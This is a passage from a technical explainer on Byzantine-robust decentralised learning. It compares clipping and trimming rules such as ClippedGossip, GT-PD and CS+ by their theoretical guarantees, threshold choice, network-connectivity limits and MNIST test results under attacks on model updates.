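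A server can compare the momenta directly, but nodes in a network exchange models, so momentum helps them less directly. It makes honest nodes' steps less noisy, which keeps their models closer together. They can then use a lower threshold without clipping each other, which reduces the largest possible hostile push, δτ. In the analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues, the noise in the momenta approaches zero as training gets longer, if the step size and a are chosen to match, so an attacker finds it harder to disguise hostile updates as noise. Momentum cannot remove differences between honest nodes that come from their data.

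In the server tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, momentum generally improved every robust rule, including the trimmed mean, not just clipping. A proof by He and colleagues also shows that local momentum speeds up decentralised training when there are no attackers.

### What the consensus theorem guarantees

He and colleagues first analyse averaging without gradient steps. Let ρ² be the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean, and let δ be the largest hostile weight at any honest node. If the nodes use suitable thresholds, then after one round the average squared distance from the old mean is at most

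(1 − γ + c√δ)² ρ²,

and the mean itself has moved by at most about c√δ ρ. With γ the spectral gap as before, 1 − γ is the effect of honest averaging alone, and c√δ covers the harm done by hostile nodes and by clipping. The proof gives c = √32, or about 5.7.

The square root comes from balancing two errors when choosing the threshold τ. A lower threshold reduces the error that hostile neighbours can cause, which is at most δτ, but it clips more of the differences from honest neighbours. The error from clipping those honest differences is at most D/τ, where D is the sum of the squared distances to the honest neighbours, each multiplied by its mixing weight. The two bounds are equal when τ = √(D/δ), and each is then √(δD). A node cannot calculate this threshold because it does not know which neighbours are honest. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) credits Gaucher and colleagues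 with a more practical choice.

In the earlier three-node line, A starts at 0, B starts at 3 and the hostile C always sends 9. Plain averaging drew both honest nodes to 9. With the ideal threshold, A does not clip, because it has no hostile neighbour, and B's threshold equals its distance from A. In the first round, A pulls B down by 1 and C pulls it up by 1, so B stays at 3 while A moves to 1. The pulls on B also cancel in later rounds, and A moves to about 1.7, then 2.1, and eventually 3. The distance between the honest nodes shrinks by a third every round, but their mean drifts from 1.5 to 3. In this case, clipping keeps the result within the range of the honest nodes' starting values, but well away from their true average.

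The formula gives sensible results in three special cases:

- **No attackers.** When δ is zero, the ideal threshold is infinite and the nodes clip nothing. The disagreement shrinks by the factor (1 − γ)², as in ordinary gossip averaging.
- **Full connection.** When γ is 1, the squared distance that remains is at most c²δρ². This has the same form as the guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues require of a robust rule at a server.
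- **Consensus already reached.** When ρ is zero, the ideal threshold is also zero, so the nodes ignore all their neighbours and stay in agreement.

The last case also explains how clipping avoids the collapse in the earlier example with honest models (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) and a hostile node that always sends (0,0,0). Repeated trimming took the honest nodes to (0,0,0). If they instead use ClippedGossip with equal weights and the ideal threshold, all three hold (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) after one round, which is three quarters of the honest average. Their threshold then drops to zero, so the hostile node has no further influence. In training, however, a zero threshold would be harmful because, as *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) points out, it would stop a node from learning anything from its neighbours' data.

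The theorem guarantees that disagreement shrinks only if c√δ is smaller than γ, which means

δ < γ² / 32.

Even in a fully connected network, the hostile weight must therefore stay below about 3%. With a gap of 0.131, it must stay below 0.05%. He and colleagues write that ClippedGossip is provably robust with a gap of 0.35 and 10% attackers, but the constant in their proof gives a limit of about 0.4% at that gap. Better constants could raise these limits, but every method needs good connections, as they prove using an example of two tightly connected groups of honest nodes joined by a single link.

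### What the training theorem guarantees

The second theorem covers the full training loop. It assumes that the honest subgraph is connected, that gradients change smoothly as the model changes, and that the hostile weight δ is at most of the order γ². The error need not be convex, so the theorem applies to neural networks, and nodes may hold different data. The guarantees for BRIDGE are much weaker in these settings.

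He and colleagues measure progress by the squared length of the honest nodes' average gradient, taken at their average model. This is zero at a stationary point. Averaged over a long training run, it falls to at most the order of

δζ² / γ².

The heterogeneity ζ² is the average squared distance between an honest node's gradient and the mean of all honest gradients. Differences in data keep driving the honest models apart, and averaging brings them together slowly when γ is small. The nodes then need wide thresholds to let honest models through, but these also let hostile nodes shift the honest models further. The disagreement between honest nodes still tends to zero as training runs get longer, because longer runs use smaller steps.

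Without attackers, the remaining error is zero, however much the nodes' data differ. It is also zero under attack if all honest nodes have the same data distribution, because momentum averages out the sampling noise. In a fully connected network, the error is of order δζ², the same order as for a leading method that relies on a trusted server.

Attackers also slow training down. To bring the squared gradient within ε of its final level, the nodes need a number of rounds whose leading term is of the order

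(σ² / ε²)(1/r + δ/γ²),

where r is the number of honest nodes. Adding honest nodes reduces the first term in the second bracket. It does not reduce the second term unless it also lowers the hostile weight or improves the connections.

The proof again requires a very strict condition, δ ≤ γ²/10,240. In a fully connected network with equal weights, this allows one hostile node among 10,240. At that limit, the bound on the final squared gradient is still about 3ζ², so the theorem is more informative about how the error grows than about how large it is. He and colleagues note that a more careful proof could improve the constants and that their method performed well when a sixth of the nodes were hostile.

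### Tests under attack

He and colleagues tested the consensus theorem with four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200, and two hostile nodes linked to the middle ones. They varied the link weights so that the hostile weight δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 and the spectral gap γ from about 0.03 down to 0.000005. The trimmed mean and the median performed identically and left a large error even at the smallest δ and largest γ. A trimmed mean that accounts for mixing weights did better, but not as well as ClippedGossip. ClippedGossip's error rose almost in proportion to δ/γ², as the theory predicts, and neither δ nor γ alone explained it.

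The attack in this test was mild, as the hostile nodes cancelled only 5% of the pull on each middle node from its honest neighbours and would have slowed plain averaging only slightly. The trimmed mean failed mainly because it discarded honest values from the other side of the network. ClippedGossip used the ideal threshold, which a real node cannot calculate, although the trimmed mean likewise used the true number of hostile neighbours. However, ClippedGossip still worked well when δ/γ² was low enough, even though every combination of δ and γ exceeded the theorem's limit by a factor of more than a thousand.

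For training tests with MNIST digits, the researchers built two sparse networks in which the honest nodes held different data:

- **Small-world network.** Ten honest nodes formed a ring in which each link had a 15% chance of being moved to a random node. Two hostile nodes each had links into the ring. The reported spectral gap was 0.084.
- **Torus.** This was the wrap-around grid of nine honest nodes mentioned earlier, with a gap of 0.131 and again two hostile nodes attached.

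The hostile nodes used four attacks. In the two crude ones, they trained on false labels or reversed the direction of their updates (bit flipping). The other two were designed to be inconspicuous. In "a little is enough" (ALIE), the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest models and send a model that differs from the mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation. In inner product manipulation (IPM), they send a small vector that points in the opposite direction to the average honest update.

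ClippedGossip, with a fixed threshold of 1, performed very well against all four attacks on both networks. The geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, came second, and the trimmed mean did worse. All methods generally did better on the torus, which has the larger gap. The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run on a small network.

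Two further tests examined networks in which the trimmed mean has no guarantee. In the first, five honest nodes with the same data distribution formed a ring. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack when each node had two hostile neighbours, but both failed across the whole ring when one node had three hostile neighbours and only two honest ones. ClippedGossip succeeded in both cases. Its low threshold of 0.1 kept each node's model close to what the node learned by itself, and a node can learn a good model alone when all nodes have the same data distribution.

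The result of the second test is harder to attribute to nodes training alone. Ten honest nodes were split into two groups that held different data and were joined by a single link, while two hostile nodes attacked elsewhere in the network. The trimmed mean and the geometric median rejected models sent across the link because those models looked like outliers. Only ClippedGossip brought the two groups to agreement.

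Clipping did not withstand a stronger attack at the bottleneck. In another network of two groups, with eleven honest nodes in total, the researchers attached up to three hostile nodes near the link between the groups. These nodes more than cancelled the influence of honest neighbours. Accuracy fell sharply as the weight given to the hostile nodes increased. At high weights, the average of all the honest models performed worse than the average within either group, because the groups had settled on different solutions.

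### Adding gradient tracking and random link dropout

*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) presents GT-PD, a method that combines own-model clipping with two other techniques.

The first addition is gradient tracking. Each node keeps a second vector, the tracker, which estimates the network's average gradient. In every round, the node averages its tracker with its neighbours' trackers and adds the change in its own gradient since the previous round. It then updates its model with the tracker instead of its own gradient. Without attackers, this lets nodes with different data converge on the best common model. GT-PD clips neighbours' models around the node's own model and neighbours' trackers around its own tracker.

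Because all nodes use the same threshold, τ, clipping honest messages slows agreement but does not shift the honest average. Suppose two honest neighbours hold 1.0 and 1.5, their mixing weight is 1/6, and τ is 0.3. Each clips the difference between them from 0.5 to 0.3, so one moves up by 0.05, the other moves down by 0.05, and their average stays at 1.25. Dezhboro and colleagues proved that these changes cancel for every pair of honest nodes. Trimming, by contrast, can shift the honest average, as shown earlier.

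The second addition drops links at random. A node scores each neighbour from 0 to 8 by how much the neighbour's model and tracker differ from its own, relative to their size. The tests were set up to keep a link active whenever its score S was at most 3, and otherwise to keep it active in a given round with probability e^−(S − 3). The weight of an inactive link goes to the node's own model, so the weights stay symmetric and still add up to one.

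Gradient tracking also creates a new weakness. If an attacker shifts the trackers, the shift stays in their average permanently, and later shifts add to it. A variant called GT-PD-L therefore discards 10% of the trackers' past in every round, which limits the accumulated shift to nine times the largest shift possible in one round. This also discards some honest information.

Dezhboro and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST with a linear classifier and a network of 20 nodes, four of them hostile. Each node had four neighbours, and the data differed between nodes. The threshold was 1.5. The table gives the accuracy after 30 epochs.

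| Attack | GT-PD-L | GT-PD | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip: reversed and enlarged honest average | 86.9% | 86.5% | 82.6% |
| ALIE | 88.3% | 5.9% | 84.0% |
| IPM | 86.7% | 84.2% | 84.6% |

GT-PD-L beat the trimmed mean by 4.3 percentage points under the first two attacks and by 2.1 under IPM. The collapse of GT-PD under ALIE shows how much the forgetting matters. Clipping and forgetting provided all the protection under ALIE. Dropout did not help, since links to hostile nodes stayed active 33% of the time, compared with 21% for links between honest nodes. ALIE produces models close to the honest average, so a trust score based on distance can be higher for them than for honest models trained on unusual data.

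The comparison put the trimmed mean at a disadvantage, because BRIDGE requires at least nine neighbours per node when there are four hostile nodes, and each node here had only four neighbours. Dezhboro and colleagues did not test ClippedGossip, so their results do not show whether tracking and dropout improve on own-model clipping with momentum. They also report that, under IPM, dropout keeps a hostile link with an average probability below 0.4%, but their stated settings allow no probability below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

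The guarantees for GT-PD-L apply to strongly convex problems and assume that nodes do not clip honest messages. The threshold must therefore exceed the disagreement among honest nodes, but a larger threshold also lets hostile messages shift honest models further, which increases that disagreement. Dezhboro and colleagues show that a suitable threshold exists if the hostile weight is small enough. Their limit on this weight is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. The hostile weight in their experiment exceeded the limit.

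## Setting the amount to trim or clip

The consensus theorem for ClippedGossip relies on the ideal threshold √(D/δ), which a node cannot calculate because D is a weighted sum of squared distances to its honest neighbours only. He and colleagues offer a practical adaptive rule that uses only the neighbours closest to the node's own model. In Gaucher and colleagues' version, the formula is the same, but the sum runs over as many of the closest neighbours as the node has honest neighbours. A hostile neighbour can take an honest one's place in the sum if it is closer, so with equal weights the adaptive threshold is never higher than the ideal one.

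The adaptive rule performed well in all of He and colleagues' experiments, and small changes to the threshold made little difference. However, they did not prove anything about this rule, and the guarantee applies only to a method that nobody can run.

### What a wrong threshold costs

The earlier node holds 1.0, its honest neighbours hold 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and a hostile neighbour holds 50. The neighbours' values differ from the node's by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 49. If every link has a weight of 1, the honest differences add up to 0.1, and the node should move by 0.1 times its step size.

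In the worst case, what clipping cuts off the honest differences and what it lets the hostile neighbours add come to a total error of

Σ max(ℓⱼ − τ, 0) + bτ,

where the sum runs over the honest neighbours and ℓⱼ is the length of the difference from neighbour j. In the example, b is 1.

| Threshold τ | Lost from honest differences | Added by the hostile neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
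| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A threshold of zero makes the node ignore its neighbours and train alone, so the damage is limited to what it fails to learn from them, while raising the threshold can increase the damage without limit. The best thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.3, where exactly one honest difference is longer than the threshold. In general, the total is lowest when the honest weight above the threshold equals b, because a small change in the threshold then increases one part of the total as much as it reduces the other.

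No constant threshold stays in the right range throughout training. If the honest differences were a hundred times larger, at −20, −10, 10 and 30, a threshold of 0.3 would clip all four to a magnitude of 0.3, and their sum would fall from 10 to 0. Once the honest nodes agree, any positive threshold is too high, which is what caused the earlier drift from 1.0 to 2.0 over twenty rounds.

A constant threshold can still work well on a particular task, as 1 did in the MNIST tests of ClippedGossip. Wu and colleagues object that such settings depend on the task and are hard to tune. The same problem arises when a server does the aggregating. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues report in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that clipping gradients at a fixed threshold before aggregation helped against some attacks but was useless or harmful against others.

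### A robust sum of differences

Gaucher and colleagues address the problem with a framework called robust gossip. Node i updates its model by

xᵢ ← xᵢ + η F(z₁, z₂, …), where zⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ.

Here η is the communication step size, and F is a rule that combines the differences using the link weights. If F just sums the weighted differences, this is ordinary gossip averaging. Trimming and clipping are other choices of F, and one theorem covers every F that meets the following condition.

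A rule F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if

‖F − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ b Σⱼ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²,

where both sums run over the honest neighbours. The inequality must hold for all possible differences and for every way of choosing the hostile neighbours, as long as their total weight is at most b. In words, the result must be close to the sum that the node would get from its honest neighbours alone. The permitted error grows with the hostile weight and with the distance between the node and its honest neighbours. The number ρ measures the quality of the rule, and lower is better.

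If every honest neighbour agrees with the node, the right-hand side is zero, so the node must not move, whatever the hostile neighbours send. No fixed positive threshold can guarantee this.

Robustness criteria for servers usually limit the error relative to the spread of the honest vectors around their mean. The condition here limits it relative to the honest vectors' distances from the node's own model. The sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from the mean, so this condition is easier to meet. It suits rules that treat the node's own model as a trusted centre.

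Halving ρ doubles the hostile weight for which the framework guarantees progress on a given network. Gaucher and colleagues also show that no rule can have a ρ below 1.

### Discarding the longest differences or clipping them

One choice of F, which Gaucher and colleagues call the geometric trimmed sum, discards the b longest differences and adds up the rest. Unlike BRIDGE, which trims each coordinate separately, this rule keeps or discards each neighbour's whole model. When link weights are unequal, it discards a total weight of exactly b, ignoring part of one neighbour's weight if necessary.

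CS+ sorts the differences by length and clips any longer than the 2b-th longest to that length, without discarding any. Ideal clipping instead uses the length of the b-th longest honest difference, but a node cannot identify that difference.

In the example, the differences have lengths 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 49, and b is 1. Trimming discards 49 and returns 0.1, which is the sum of the honest differences. CS+ shortens 49 to the second-longest length, 0.3, and returns 0.4. Ideal clipping does the same, because the longest honest difference is also 0.3. The ideal threshold for ClippedGossip is √0.15, or about 0.39, which gives 0.49.

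Trimming does best here because the attack is crude. If the hostile neighbour sends 0.71 instead of 50, its difference of −0.29 is slightly smaller in magnitude than the largest honest difference, 0.3, so trimming discards the honest difference and keeps the hostile one. The table compares the sums, which should be 0.10 in both cases.

| Rule | Hostile neighbour sends 50 | Hostile neighbour sends 0.71 | Proved ρ |
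|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the longest difference | 0.10 | −0.49 | 4 |
| CS+ | 0.40 | −0.20 | 2 |
| Ideal clipping | 0.40 | −0.19 | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal threshold | 0.49 | −0.19 | 4 |

The attacker can push the trimmed sum almost 0.6 away from the honest one, but can push CS+ no further than 0.3. Gaucher and colleagues warn that badly designed attacks make trimming look better than it is, because the nodes discard the hostile messages and then train as if nobody had attacked. In their own tests, they searched for the most damaging message for each node separately.

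The values of ρ come from short arguments. Under trimming, every hostile difference that survives takes the place of an honest one that is at least as long, so the total error is at most twice the combined length of the discarded honest differences. Their weight is at most b, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared error is at most 4b times the weighted sum of squared honest lengths. The factor of 4 cannot be lowered, because the error is almost 2L when one honest neighbour is at distance L, the other honest neighbours agree with the node, and a hostile neighbour sends a model at almost the same distance on the opposite side.

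With CS+, the differences at or above the threshold have a total weight of 2b. Hostile neighbours account for at most b of this, so the honest share is between b and 2b. Because the honest share is at least b, the hostile neighbours add no more than the honest differences still contribute after clipping. The total error is therefore at most the combined length of those honest differences before clipping, and since their weight is at most 2b, ρ is 2. If the honest share were exactly b, ρ would be 1, which is what ideal clipping achieves. Whether a practical rule can reach 1 in general is an open question.

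With equal weights and a single hostile neighbour, CS+ matches ideal clipping, because its error never exceeds the longest honest difference. It can do worse when there are more hostile neighbours. Suppose a node has three honest neighbours, each 1 above it, and two hostile ones that send back the node's own model, so that their differences from it are 0. With b = 2, CS+ uses the fourth-longest difference, which is 0, so the node stays where it is and the error is 3. Ideal clipping would use a threshold of 1, and the two hostile neighbours could then cause an error of at most 2.

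The ρ of 4 for ClippedGossip is due more to the proof than to the rule. The proof bounds the loss ℓ − τ by ℓ²/τ, but the loss is also at most ℓ²/(4τ), because (ℓ − 2τ)² is never negative. With this tighter bound, the same threshold gives a ρ of about 1.6. The important difference between ClippedGossip and CS+ is that a node can calculate the threshold for CS+ but not for ClippedGossip.

The CS+ threshold also adjusts during training. If all the differences grow a hundredfold, so does the threshold. If the honest nodes agree, only hostile differences can be non-zero, so the 2b-th longest difference is zero and the nodes stay in agreement. In the drift example, they would all have remained at 1.0.

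Gaucher and colleagues compared the practical rules on MNIST digits with 26 honest nodes in two fully linked groups of 13. Each node also had eight links to the other group, and between one and eleven hostile neighbours attacked every honest node. CS+ was highly resilient. An attack that tries to split the network in two did more damage to trimming by length, to ClippedGossip with its adaptive threshold, and to iterative outlier scissor, the filtering rule of Wu and colleagues, than to CS+. Each result comes from a single run. In a version of this test that they published in February 2025, the nodes held more similar data, and ClippedGossip performed about as well as CS+ up to eight hostile neighbours per node, even though its adaptive threshold lacks a proof.

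### How other rules choose what to remove

Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour averaging in 2023 for networks in which every node is linked to every other. Each node discards the b models farthest from its own and averages the rest. Gaucher and colleagues show that this is the same as trimming by length with equal weights, so ρ is again 4. In the example, the node moves from 1.0 to the honest average of 1.02 when the hostile neighbour sends 50, but to 0.90 when it sends 0.71.

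In Wu and colleagues' iterative outlier scissor, each node estimates how many of its neighbours are hostile and discards that many models one at a time, but never its own. The node measures distances from the weighted average instead of from its own model.

Recalculating the average after each removal prevents one very distant model from distorting the comparison of the others. But a hostile model near the honest ones can still cause the node to discard an honest model. When the hostile neighbour sends 0.71 and all weights are equal, the first average is 0.97. The honest 1.3 is farther from that average than 0.71 is, so the node discards 1.3 and again ends at 0.90.

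In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (2024), Yang and Ghaderi have each node remove suspicious models and then clip the remaining ones around its own model. Removal excludes crude messages such as 50, and clipping limits the influence of any hostile models that remain.

Allouah and colleagues' adaptive robust clipping, which runs at a server, replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on the gradients received. According to Gaucher and colleagues, it chooses this threshold in the same way as CS+. The server has no trusted model to use as a centre, so it clips the gradients themselves and then passes them to a second robust rule, such as the trimmed mean. The guarantee covers both steps together, whereas CS+ needs no second rule.

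Proofs for systems with a central server also favour clipping over coordinate-wise trimming. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) compares rules by their largest possible squared error, relative to the spread of the honest gradients. With 20 participants, two of them hostile, its formulas give about 0.29 for a form of centered clipping and 1.31 for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. No rule can do better than 0.125. If a node with 20 neighbours applies the trimmed mean to differences, the 1.31 corresponds to a ρ of about 12, and the formula never gives a ρ below 6. The figures for clipping and trimming are upper limits, so the trimmed mean may do better in practice.

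### One threshold for all nodes or one for each

Clipping honest messages does not shift the honest average if all nodes use the same threshold, as in GT-PD, but it can if their thresholds differ. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut, 2026) studies the choice of threshold through the dual approach to optimisation, which treats agreement as a constraint on each link. Every link has a variable that records how much its two nodes have changed each other's models so far. The gradient for this variable is the difference between the two models, and clipping the gradient limits how much the nodes can change each other's models in one round. For plain averaging with a common threshold, this gives the same updates as ClippedGossip.

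The nodes have to coordinate to set a common threshold, and it cannot guarantee that they will reach the same value. Suppose that one honest node holds 1 and the other honest nodes hold 0, while hostile nodes send 0 everywhere and control more links than the first node has to honest neighbours. A safe threshold has to clip at least as many links as the hostile nodes control, but only the first node's links have a non-zero difference, and there are too few of them. The threshold therefore has to be zero, and the first node stays at 1 forever.

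If each node instead clips twice as many differences as it has hostile neighbours, the honest nodes do converge to a common model, although it may not be their original average. This is the CS+ threshold with equal weights. In each round, the disagreement shrinks to at most

1 − (2γ / (1 + γ)) · (1 − c√δ / γ)

of what it was. Here γ is again the ratio of μ₂ to the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian, and δ is the largest number of hostile neighbours at any honest node, divided by that largest eigenvalue. The constant c is 2 for clipping and 4 for trimming by length with the same threshold.

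The rates of the two methods therefore match up to a constant, but the constant can matter a lot. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed factor is 0.60 for clipping and 0.87 for trimming, compared with 0.33 without attackers. The proof for trimming also holds for only a quarter as many hostile neighbours as the proof for clipping. In the robust-gossip analysis, the corresponding gap is a factor of two.

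### When the assumed number is wrong

All these practical rules use an upper limit on the number or weight of hostile neighbours instead of their identities. A node has to get this limit from another source, and it cannot prove that the limit is correct from the messages it receives.

If the limit is too high, the node loses information from honest neighbours. Suppose all four neighbours in the example are honest and there is no fifth. With b = 1, CS+ clips 0.3 to 0.2 and returns a sum of 0 instead of 0.1, while trimming discards 0.3 and returns −0.2. If 2b is larger than the total weight of a node's neighbours, CS+ sets the threshold to zero and the node learns nothing from them.

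The loss is greatest at a bottleneck. If a node agrees with all its neighbours except one, and that one is its only link to another group, then with b = 1 the second-longest difference is zero and CS+ ignores the other group completely. Every (1, ρ)-robust summation has to do the same, because the distant neighbour could be the hostile one. Clipping with a fixed threshold brought the groups to agreement in the earlier test with two groups and a single link, but it lacks the guarantee that CS+ provides.

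If b is lower than the number of hostile neighbours, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose b is 1 but two hostile neighbours each send 50. Trimming discards only one of the two differences of 49. CS+ sets its threshold to 49 and so clips neither.

When b is at least 2, CS+ still limits each hostile neighbour's influence if there are slightly more than b of them. With b = 2 and three hostile neighbours, trimming lets one of them send any value. CS+ clips to the length of the fourth-longest difference, which cannot exceed that of the longest honest one. With equal weights, this protection holds for fewer than 2b hostile neighbours, although the proved value of ρ no longer applies when there are more than b. A fixed threshold limits each hostile neighbour's influence to τ per round, however many there are.

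The choice of link weights affects how much a node needs to know about the network. If every link has a weight of 1, b is the largest number of hostile neighbours, but a safe step size depends on the structure of the whole network. With Metropolis weights, nodes can use a step size of 1/2 without knowing that structure. If a node has dᵢ neighbours and k of them are hostile, the hostile ones have a total weight of at most k/(dᵢ + 1).

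A hostile neighbour can also send nothing and leave the node waiting. Gaucher and colleagues therefore let a node update its model as soon as the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. Some of the missing messages may be from slow but honest neighbours, so the node can lose honest information while still receiving hostile messages. They prove that this at most doubles ρ, from 2 to 4 for CS+.

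## How many hostile neighbours a network can tolerate

Clipping and trimming protect honest nodes only while the hostile weight is small enough, and how small it has to be depends on the honest subgraph. The share of hostile nodes in the whole network is a poor guide to whether these defences will work. In a network of ten honest nodes in a ring and one hostile node linked to each of them, 9% of the nodes are hostile. If nine more hostile nodes join and link only to the first hostile node, the share rises to 50%, but nothing changes for the honest nodes, because the first hostile node could already send them anything. If the first hostile node instead loses nine of its ten links, the share stays at 9%, but nine honest nodes no longer have a hostile neighbour.

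A hostile node can send a different message over each link, so one with ten links can do as much harm as ten with one link each. He and colleagues therefore count hostile weight instead of hostile nodes. In the examples below, every link has a weight of 1, so b, the largest hostile weight at any honest node, is the largest number of hostile neighbours any honest node has.

### Two worlds that look the same

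A single hostile node can be enough to prevent agreement if honest nodes depend on very few links. He and colleagues prove this with two groups, A and B, of n honest nodes each. Every node has a link to all the others in its group, and one link joins the two groups. A hostile node has one link into A and one into B. All nodes in A hold the value 0, and the nodes are trying to find the average of all honest values. There are two possible worlds:

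- **World 1.** The nodes in B also hold 0. The hostile node behaves as if it belonged to a third group of n nodes that all hold 1. The true average is 0.
- **World 2.** The nodes in B hold 1. The hostile node behaves as if it belonged to a third group of n nodes that all hold 0. The true average is 0.5.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The nodes in A know only what reaches them over their links, and nothing shows which of the two links out of A leads to the real group.
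2. The hostile node can work out everything that a real third group would send. It also has a link to B, so B reacts to the invented group as it would to a real one.
3. In both worlds, A therefore receives messages from one group that started at 0 and another that started at 1.
4. The nodes in A must reach the same answer in both worlds. Since the correct answers are 0 and 0.5, they are wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

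The error is just as large with a hundred nodes in each group as with ten, even though the hostile node then controls only two of 9,903 links instead of two of 93.

The argument depends on the hostile node being able to invent a group. If every participant had a digital signature and an identity known to all, A could check that the members of the third group did not exist. He et al. reject this solution for general networks because it requires a shared register of identities and communication that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

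Algebraic connectivity (μ₂) shows how fragile these networks are. It is about 0.17 for two groups of ten nodes joined by a single link, and about 0.02 for two groups of a hundred. Almost every honest node in the larger network has 99 honest neighbours instead of nine, but information crosses between the groups more slowly.

### The limit for any method

In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues published a general limit. A guarantee that depends only on μ₂ and b is possible only if

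2b < μ₂.

The guarantee requires only that, whatever models the honest nodes start with, communication reduces the mean squared distance between their models and the average of those starting models.

The proof uses three groups, A, B and C, of m nodes each. Every node is linked to all the others in its own group and to k nodes in each of the other two. One whole group is hostile. The honest nodes may know the network's layout, but they don't know which group is hostile.

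Suppose that the nodes in groups A and B hold 0, and those in group C send 1. If C is hostile, the honest nodes already agree, so the guarantee requires them to stay at 0. But the nodes in A would receive the same messages if B were hostile and C honest. They must therefore keep their value whenever one of the other groups agrees with them.

Now suppose groups A and B are honest, with A at 0 and B at 1. The hostile group C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. Each honest group then has another group reporting the same value, so neither moves. The honest nodes never get closer to their average of 0.5.

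Every honest node in this network has k hostile neighbours, so b = k. The formula for μ₂ given earlier divides the squared differences across links by the squared distances from the average. With A at 0 and B at 1, there are mk links with a difference of 1, and 2m nodes at a distance of 1/2 from the average, which gives

mk / (2m/4) = 2k.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that no other choice of values gives a smaller result, so μ₂ is 2k, which is twice b. With m = 100 and k = 2, each honest node has 101 honest neighbours and only two hostile ones, yet no method can guarantee any progress.

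This limit does not depend on the number of model parameters, unlike the earlier bound for staying inside the convex hull of the honest models. This guarantee only requires the honest models to move closer to their average, which is enough for training.

### From the limit to one third and one fifth

In a fully connected network with r honest nodes, the squared differences across all links between them add up to r times the sum of their squared distances from the average, so μ₂ equals r. If f nodes are hostile, b equals f and the limit becomes 2f < r, so ten honest nodes could tolerate at most four hostile ones. The hostile share f/(f + r) must be below one third, which is the classic limit from the Byzantine generals problem.

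A practical rule needs a larger margin, which depends on ρ, the measure of a rule's error introduced earlier. Let V be the sum of the honest nodes' squared distances from their average, and S the sum of squared differences across the links between them, each multiplied by the link's weight. The definition of μ₂ implies S ≥ μ₂V. Let E² be the total squared error that the hostile nodes and the rule itself cause in the honest nodes' sums of differences. With a small enough step size η, one round gives

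V(new) ≤ V − ηS + ηE²/μ₂.

The definition of ρ limits the squared error at each node to ρb times that node's weighted sum of squared differences. Adding this up over all honest nodes counts every link twice, once from each end, so E² is at most 2ρbS. Substituting this gives

V(new) ≤ V − ηS (1 − 2ρb/μ₂).

The disagreement is therefore certain to shrink if 2ρb < μ₂. For CS+, ρ is 2 and the condition is 4b < μ₂. In a fully connected network this means 4f < r, or a hostile share below one fifth. For discarding the longest differences, ρ is 4, which lowers the limit to one ninth. The limit for CS+ also falls to one ninth if nodes update without waiting for late messages, because this doubles its ρ.

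A network that meets the condition reaches agreement, but not necessarily on the original average. In a fully connected network using CS+, with 20 honest nodes and one hostile node, the mean squared distance from that average after one round is at most 20% of its initial value. The bound for many rounds is about 65%, because the hostile node can push the average a little further each round.

### A ring is already too sparse

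Ten honest nodes in a ring have

μ₂ = 2 − 2 cos 36° ≈ 0.38,

so b has to be below 0.19. A single hostile neighbour counts as 1 and exceeds this limit more than five times over. Changing all the weights by the same factor makes no difference, because μ₂ and b change together. A ring can meet the limit with one hostile neighbour per node only if it has just three honest nodes, in which case all of them are linked to each other anyway.

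CS+ fails on the ring of ten. Suppose that five nodes in a row hold 0, the other five hold 1, and each node also has a hostile neighbour that always repeats the node's own value. A node at the boundary between the two halves differs from its three neighbours by 0, 1 and 0. With b = 1, CS+ clips to the second-largest difference, which is 0, so the node does not move. The other nodes have the same value as all their neighbours, so they do not move either, and the ring stays split forever.

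The theorem shows only that, for each combination of μ₂ and b beyond the limit, there is at least one network on which every method fails. Another network with the same two values may be safe, and a guarantee based on some other property of the network might cover it. Gaucher and colleagues note a similar mismatch in research on ordinary decentralised training, where the speed of the best algorithms is stated in terms of the spectral gap, but the known limits on speed depend on the longest distance between two nodes.

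ClippedGossip succeeded beyond the limit in some of the earlier four-node tests, although the attack was mild. The hostile weight b was at least 0.05 in those tests, so 2b was at least 0.1, while the connectivity was no more than about 0.03.

### How the proved conditions compare

The table compares the general limit with the conditions proved for particular methods. The sparse network is the ring of ten honest nodes, and the dense one has 100 honest nodes that are all linked to each other. The factor of 32 for ClippedGossip comes from its consensus theorem. γ is μ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian.

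| Method | Condition | Hostile weight allowed in the ring | Hostile nodes allowed in the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit | 2b < μ₂ | 0.19 | 49 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ₂ | 0.095 | 24 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal threshold, later proof | 8b < μ₂ | 0.048 | 12 |
| ClippedGossip, original proof | 32b < γμ₂ | 0.0011 | 3 |
| Iterative outlier scissor | 8b√r ≤ μ₂ | 0.015 | 1 |

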